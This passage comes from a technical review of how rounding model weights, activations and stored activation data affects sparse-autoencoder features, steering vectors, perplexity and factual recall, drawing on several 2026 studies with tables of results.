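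The improvement in perplexity is less striking than it looks, because Gemma was not working normally even before rounding. Its perplexity was 458.5 in the main test and 46.4 in the one with more preceding text. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, got 8.73 for the same model on the same set of Wikipedia articles. They put a beginning-of-text token at the start of every passage, and Duan's runs may have gone wrong because that token was missing. A model in this state could improve under rounding for reasons that don't apply to ordinary use, and its activations may also be unusual. The Pythia results don't have this problem. In those tests, perplexity got worse at every step, but at 7 bits it rose by only 2.3% while about one feature in seven degraded.

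How many features survive also depends strongly on the layer. In Pythia, 62.4% of features survived 6-bit rounding at the main layer, compared with 99.95% two blocks earlier, probably because less error had built up by then.

### Which features survive

If rounding adds similar amounts of noise along every direction, the features with the weakest signals should fail first. Duan found this pattern, and a feature's highest activation in the original model was the best single predictor of its survival. In Gemma at 6 bits, 5% of features survived in the quarter with the lowest peak activations, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest.

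The kind of compression seems to matter less than the strength of the feature. Duan also set the smallest 16 to 18% of weights to zero, which raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. The two methods damaged largely the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between their damage scores in both models. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones once Duan accounted for how strongly they fired. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) had already found, in almost all of 17 experiments, that rare features survive the removal of weights better than common ones.

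Two papers on steering measured directions without an SAE. A steering vector is a direction that researchers extract from contrasting texts and add to a model's activations to change its behavior. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) extracted steering vectors separately from original and rounded models and compared them. The cosine similarity between the original and rounded models' vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 with 8-bit rounding and 0.945 to 0.990 with NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) found that 8-bit rounding moved average activations by 2 to 3% of their length and NF4 by 7 to 11%, and that steering still worked with both.

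These directions survive better than most of Duan's features do at 4 bits, but the test is easier because averaging over many texts cancels much of the rounding noise. An SAE computes its features from each token separately. A direction can therefore change little while measurements of individual tokens along it become unreliable.

### When rounding deletes signal

Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded activations instead of weights. To test whether only the size of the rounding error matters, they replaced the error with two kinds of noise. One was Gaussian noise with the same average squared size in each coordinate. The other kept the size of every error but chose its sign at random.

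They first rounded the residual stream at a single block and gave models a copying task with random tokens, where the right answer is whatever followed the current token last time. These are medians over four models:

| Disturbance, 3 bits | Share of copying accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Real rounding error | 0.1% |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | 68.1% |
| Same errors with random signs | 69.5% |

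The damage came from how the signs of the errors combined. Their sizes can't explain the difference, because the first and third rows have exactly the same error sizes. Outliers made the rounding step so large that many coordinates became zero, and the deleted values were all part of the signal.

SAE features showed the same effect. At 4 bits, rounding lowered feature activations by 2.3% of their original scale overall, while matched noise raised them by 2.2%. Rounding deletes coordinates, which shrinks the active features. Random noise has no such bias, but SAE features can't go below zero, so noise can raise an inactive feature but not lower it.

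Rotating the vectors first, as QuaRot does, spreads out the outliers and largely restores the conditions behind the s/√12 rule. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this by rounding the input to every linear layer of five models to 4 bits. In the input to the matrix that maps the neurons back to the residual stream, rounding without rotation set 93 to 98% of the values to zero, which removed 19 to 31% of the vector's squared length. After a full rotation, rounding set about 20% of the values to zero and removed only 0.5% of the squared length. The total squared error was 2.1 to 2.6% of the squared length, close to the 2.5% that the rule gives for the example with 50 active features. With rotation, matched noise damaged copying 81 to 121% as much as the real error.

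A rotation preserves the geometry of the feature directions, so whether the same features survive rounding can depend only on which axes the rounding uses. Heavy losses without rotation are therefore not evidence against features being directions.

### What perplexity misses

The two kinds of error also explain when perplexity is a reliable guide. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared it with accuracy on trivia questions that models had to answer from memory. Within each model, perplexity ranked 33 of 34 pairs of settings in the right order. It was a much worse measure of how much accuracy the models had lost. With the best 4-bit settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16% in three of the models, while accuracy on two sets of questions fell by 10 to 22%.

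The table gives results for TriviaQA, one of these sets. "Clipping" means using a smaller scale factor, which cuts off the largest values and makes the grid finer for the rest.

| Model and setting | Perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 7.81 | 56.2% |
| 4 bits, rotated, best clipping | 8.36 | 50.3% |
| 4 bits, rotated, no clipping | 8.84 | 44.6% |
| Gaussian noise matched to the previous row | 8.94 | 20.1% |
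| Qwen3 1.7B, original | 9.39 | 35.5% |
| 4 bits, rotated, heavy clipping | 14.19 | 23.8% |
| 6 bits, not rotated | 14.98 | 12.5% |

In the last two rows, perplexity differs by less than 6%, but the model without rotation answers only about half as many questions. The other three models showed no clear gap of this kind on question answering. In two of the four models, removing rotation hurt the ability to find information in a given text more than expected from perplexity, though the evidence for one was borderline. Sathyanarayanan and Xu could not say why these models were affected and the others were not.

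Total error can be misleading, even after rotation. The Gaussian noise had the same average squared size as the real error and almost the same effect on perplexity, but destroyed far more of Llama's knowledge. Randomizing only the signs of the real errors did about as much damage as leaving them unchanged. The distribution of the real errors' sizes, which the Gaussian noise did not copy, therefore protected the model.

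Rounding mostly removed obscure facts. In three of the four models, the best 4-bit setting lost 43 to 51% of the correct answers that no other tested model gave, but only 6 to 9% of those that all the others gave. Such losses barely affect perplexity because common patterns dominate ordinary text.

A rare fact need not be a rare feature, so this doesn't conflict with Duan's finding that rare features are fairly robust. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small quantized models can still write rare words they can no longer define. It suggests one way to reconcile the results, which is that recovering a precise meaning may require many features at once, so slightly blurring all of them does more harm than blurring any one. The paper leaves testing this inside a model to future work.

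### Retraining on compressed activations

A fixed SAE can show only whether known features are still readable. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, asked whether a new SAE trained on compressed data would still find the same features. This question matters in practice because the training data take up a lot of space. An activation vector from the smallest GPT-2 takes 3,072 bytes at 32 bits per coordinate, while the corresponding token takes two bytes.

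Yeung stored activation vectors for 20 million tokens from one layer of GPT-2, compressed copies of them in different ways, and trained a TopK SAE on each copy. Each SAE had 12,288 features, with 32 active on each token. Every run used the same starting weights and the same tokens in the same order, so only the stored values differed. A feature counts as kept if some feature of the new SAE has a correlation above 0.9 with it on uncompressed activations. As in Duan's test, the comparison includes only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens.

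Two controls provide reference points for the percentages. Retraining on identical data reproduced the original SAE exactly, so the ceiling is 100%. Changing only the random seed kept 23.0%, which serves as the floor. A storage method that keeps less than 23.0% changes the dictionary more than a new seed does.

| Data used for retraining | Bytes per token | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Identical data | 3,072 | 100% |
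| One value in a million changed by the smallest possible step | 3,072 | 70.5% |
| 16-bit numbers | 1,536 | 60.6% |
| 8 bits, one scale factor per token | 772 | 46.6% |
| 4 bits, standardized first | 388 | 38.0% |
| Original data, new seed | 3,072 | 23.0% |
| 4 bits, one scale factor per token | 388 | 15.6% |
| 256 principal components | 512 | 7.8% |
| Random projection to 256 dimensions | 512 | 2.8% |

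Naive 4-bit storage fails because of outliers. Standardizing each coordinate before rounding (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) fixes this, reducing the error from 46% of the vector's length to 10%. Adding a random rotation made no detectable difference.

The results look better for features that training finds reliably. Of 4,860 features, 774 also appeared in both SAEs trained with other seeds. Storage at 16 bits kept 95.7% of these 774, 4-bit storage with standardization and rotation kept 88.8%, and naive 4-bit storage kept 58.9%. PCA kept 34.8% and random projection kept 16.3%.

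The ranking also held at two layers of Pythia 1.4B for the methods Yeung tried there, which did not include PCA or random projection. Naive 4-bit storage did even worse in Pythia, keeping 2.8% and 0.8% of features, against floors of 15.7% and 18.4%. The percentages depend heavily on the setup. Training ten times as long raised GPT-2's floor from 23.0% to 42.3%. With JumpReLU SAEs, which use a learned threshold for each atom instead of TopK, all the good storage methods were within a few percentage points of the floor.

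### Why one value in a million matters

The second row of the table is odd. Yeung changed 15,335 of the data set's about 15 billion values, each by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows, and this caused a loss of 29.5 percentage points. Changing 77 values caused about the same loss.

So small a change can't have removed any information about features. It matters because SAE training amplifies small differences. Once two runs have slightly different weights, TopK will sometimes choose different atoms for the same token, those atoms then receive different updates, and the runs drift further apart. Yeung tested the role of timing by disturbing a single batch of data by one part in ten million:

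| Step at which the disturbance occurred, out of 8,000 | Features kept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.7% |
| 4,000 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 100% |

Disturbing every batch by this amount kept 66.0% of the features, so nearly all of the feature loss came from the disturbance at the start of training. Early on, the run could still approach many different dictionaries, and a tiny change determines which one. By the halfway point, the run has settled. This result comes from a single seed, and part of the effect may arise because the first batch also sets one of the SAE's starting values.

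Most of the features counted as lost had only shifted. With a required correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the SAE that was trained with one value in a million changed kept 89.8% of the features.

Even a tiny change can lower the share of features kept by about 30 points if it affects the early part of training, and beyond that the share barely falls until the errors become fairly large. Increasing random noise a thousandfold, from one ten-millionth of the vectors' length to one ten-thousandth, lowered the share only from 66.0% to 60.6%. A share of 60% therefore doesn't mean that two fifths of the information is gone. Most of the 39.4-point drop with 16-bit storage comes from instability in training, but subtracting that instability wouldn't isolate the effect of rounding, because the two effects need not add up. The useful comparisons are between storage methods, and between each method and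 the floor.

Yeung also checked whether matched features do the same thing in the model, by removing a feature from GPT-2's activations and then removing its best match. The two removals changed the predictions in nearly the same way for 38.7% of features with standardized 4-bit storage, 23.0% with a new seed and 12.7% with naive 4-bit storage. These shares are close to those from the correlation test, so the ranking isn't an artifact of matching features by correlation.

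### Projection compared with rounding

The comparison between PCA and rounding is the most relevant to the linear representation hypothesis. Keeping 256 principal components changed the vectors less than naive 4-bit rounding did, but kept half as many features. Compared with standardized 4-bit rounding, PCA used a third more storage and kept about a fifth as many features.

Superposition predicts such a result, because thousands of feature directions would be spread over all 768 dimensions. Rounding adds a little error to every direction, but projection removes 512 dimensions. A feature with a random direction would lose about two thirds of its squared length, and features that differed mainly in the missing dimensions would become hard to tell apart. A better decoder might not help, because projection leaves only 256 dimensions. By the formula given earlier for typical inputs, basis pursuit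 needs about 380 to identify 32 active features among 12,288.

This is good evidence that the features an SAE finds don't lie in a small shared subspace, but for three reasons it is weaker evidence that the network itself uses sparse directions.

An SAE can only find directions. If GPT-2 stored something on a circle or in an onion code, the SAE would represent it with atoms, and those atoms would probably also survive mild rounding and fail when 512 dimensions were removed. The same might happen with structureless vectors, so this experiment also needs the Gaussian control suggested earlier for reconstruction errors.

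Second, standardized rounding left an error of about 10% of the vectors' length, while PCA with 256 components left a larger one. PCA also used 16 bits for each component. At 4 bits each, it could have kept all of the roughly 768 components in less space. The experiment is evidence against dropping dimensions, but it doesn't rule out using PCA to choose the axes for rounding.

Third, some features survived the projection. Steering vectors for sentiment and news topics had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the originals after PCA, and had almost the same effect on the model's predictions. A linear probe for sentiment lost only half a percentage point of accuracy, although its direction had a cosine similarity of just 0.50 with the original probe's. Broad properties like these apparently have strong components in the directions that PCA keeps. The atoms that disappear are mostly finer ones,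 and a matching test can't show whether GPT-2 relies on them. Yeung notes that counting the features that reappear after retraining can't establish whether they are the model's own.

### Uses for engineers and interpretability researchers

For engineers, a fixed SAE shows damage in more detail than perplexity does, since it identifies which features have become unreliable. It is less useful for choosing between compression methods. Yeung found that it ranked 15 ways of producing or storing activations in almost the same order as the distance between the original and compressed vectors, which can be measured without an SAE. Much of what the SAE measures is how far rounding noise pushes features past the TopK cutoff. For noise-like errors, Yeung used the size of the noise and how narrowly each feature normally makes the cutoff to predict which features would be damaged, with a median rank correlation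 of 0.98.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu recommend two simpler checks. The first is to test the model on factual questions as well as measuring perplexity. The second is to divide the largest value in each rounded vector by the typical size of the vector's values. After a full rotation, this ratio should be about 4. In Qwen3 4B it was about 7 for one type of input, because a common rotation method could rotate vectors of that width only in separate blocks. Rotating the whole vector at once reduced the drop in TriviaQA score from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

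Interpretability researchers can save storage by using standardized 4-bit vectors, which take about a quarter of the space of 16-bit ones. The same disk can then hold vectors from almost four times as much text. At the scale Yeung tested, however, the extra text didn't make the resulting features agree any better with those of a reference SAE, and training ran at most 9% faster.

Rounding also affects how well interpretability findings carry over from one model to another. Researchers usually study full-precision models, while many users run rounded ones. Duan's results suggest that an SAE trained on a full-precision model may misrepresent a good share of the features in its rounded version. Testing the SAE on the rounded model takes only two passes over the same text. Steering vectors are easier to carry over because researchers can extract them again from the rounded model, and they come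 out nearly the same.
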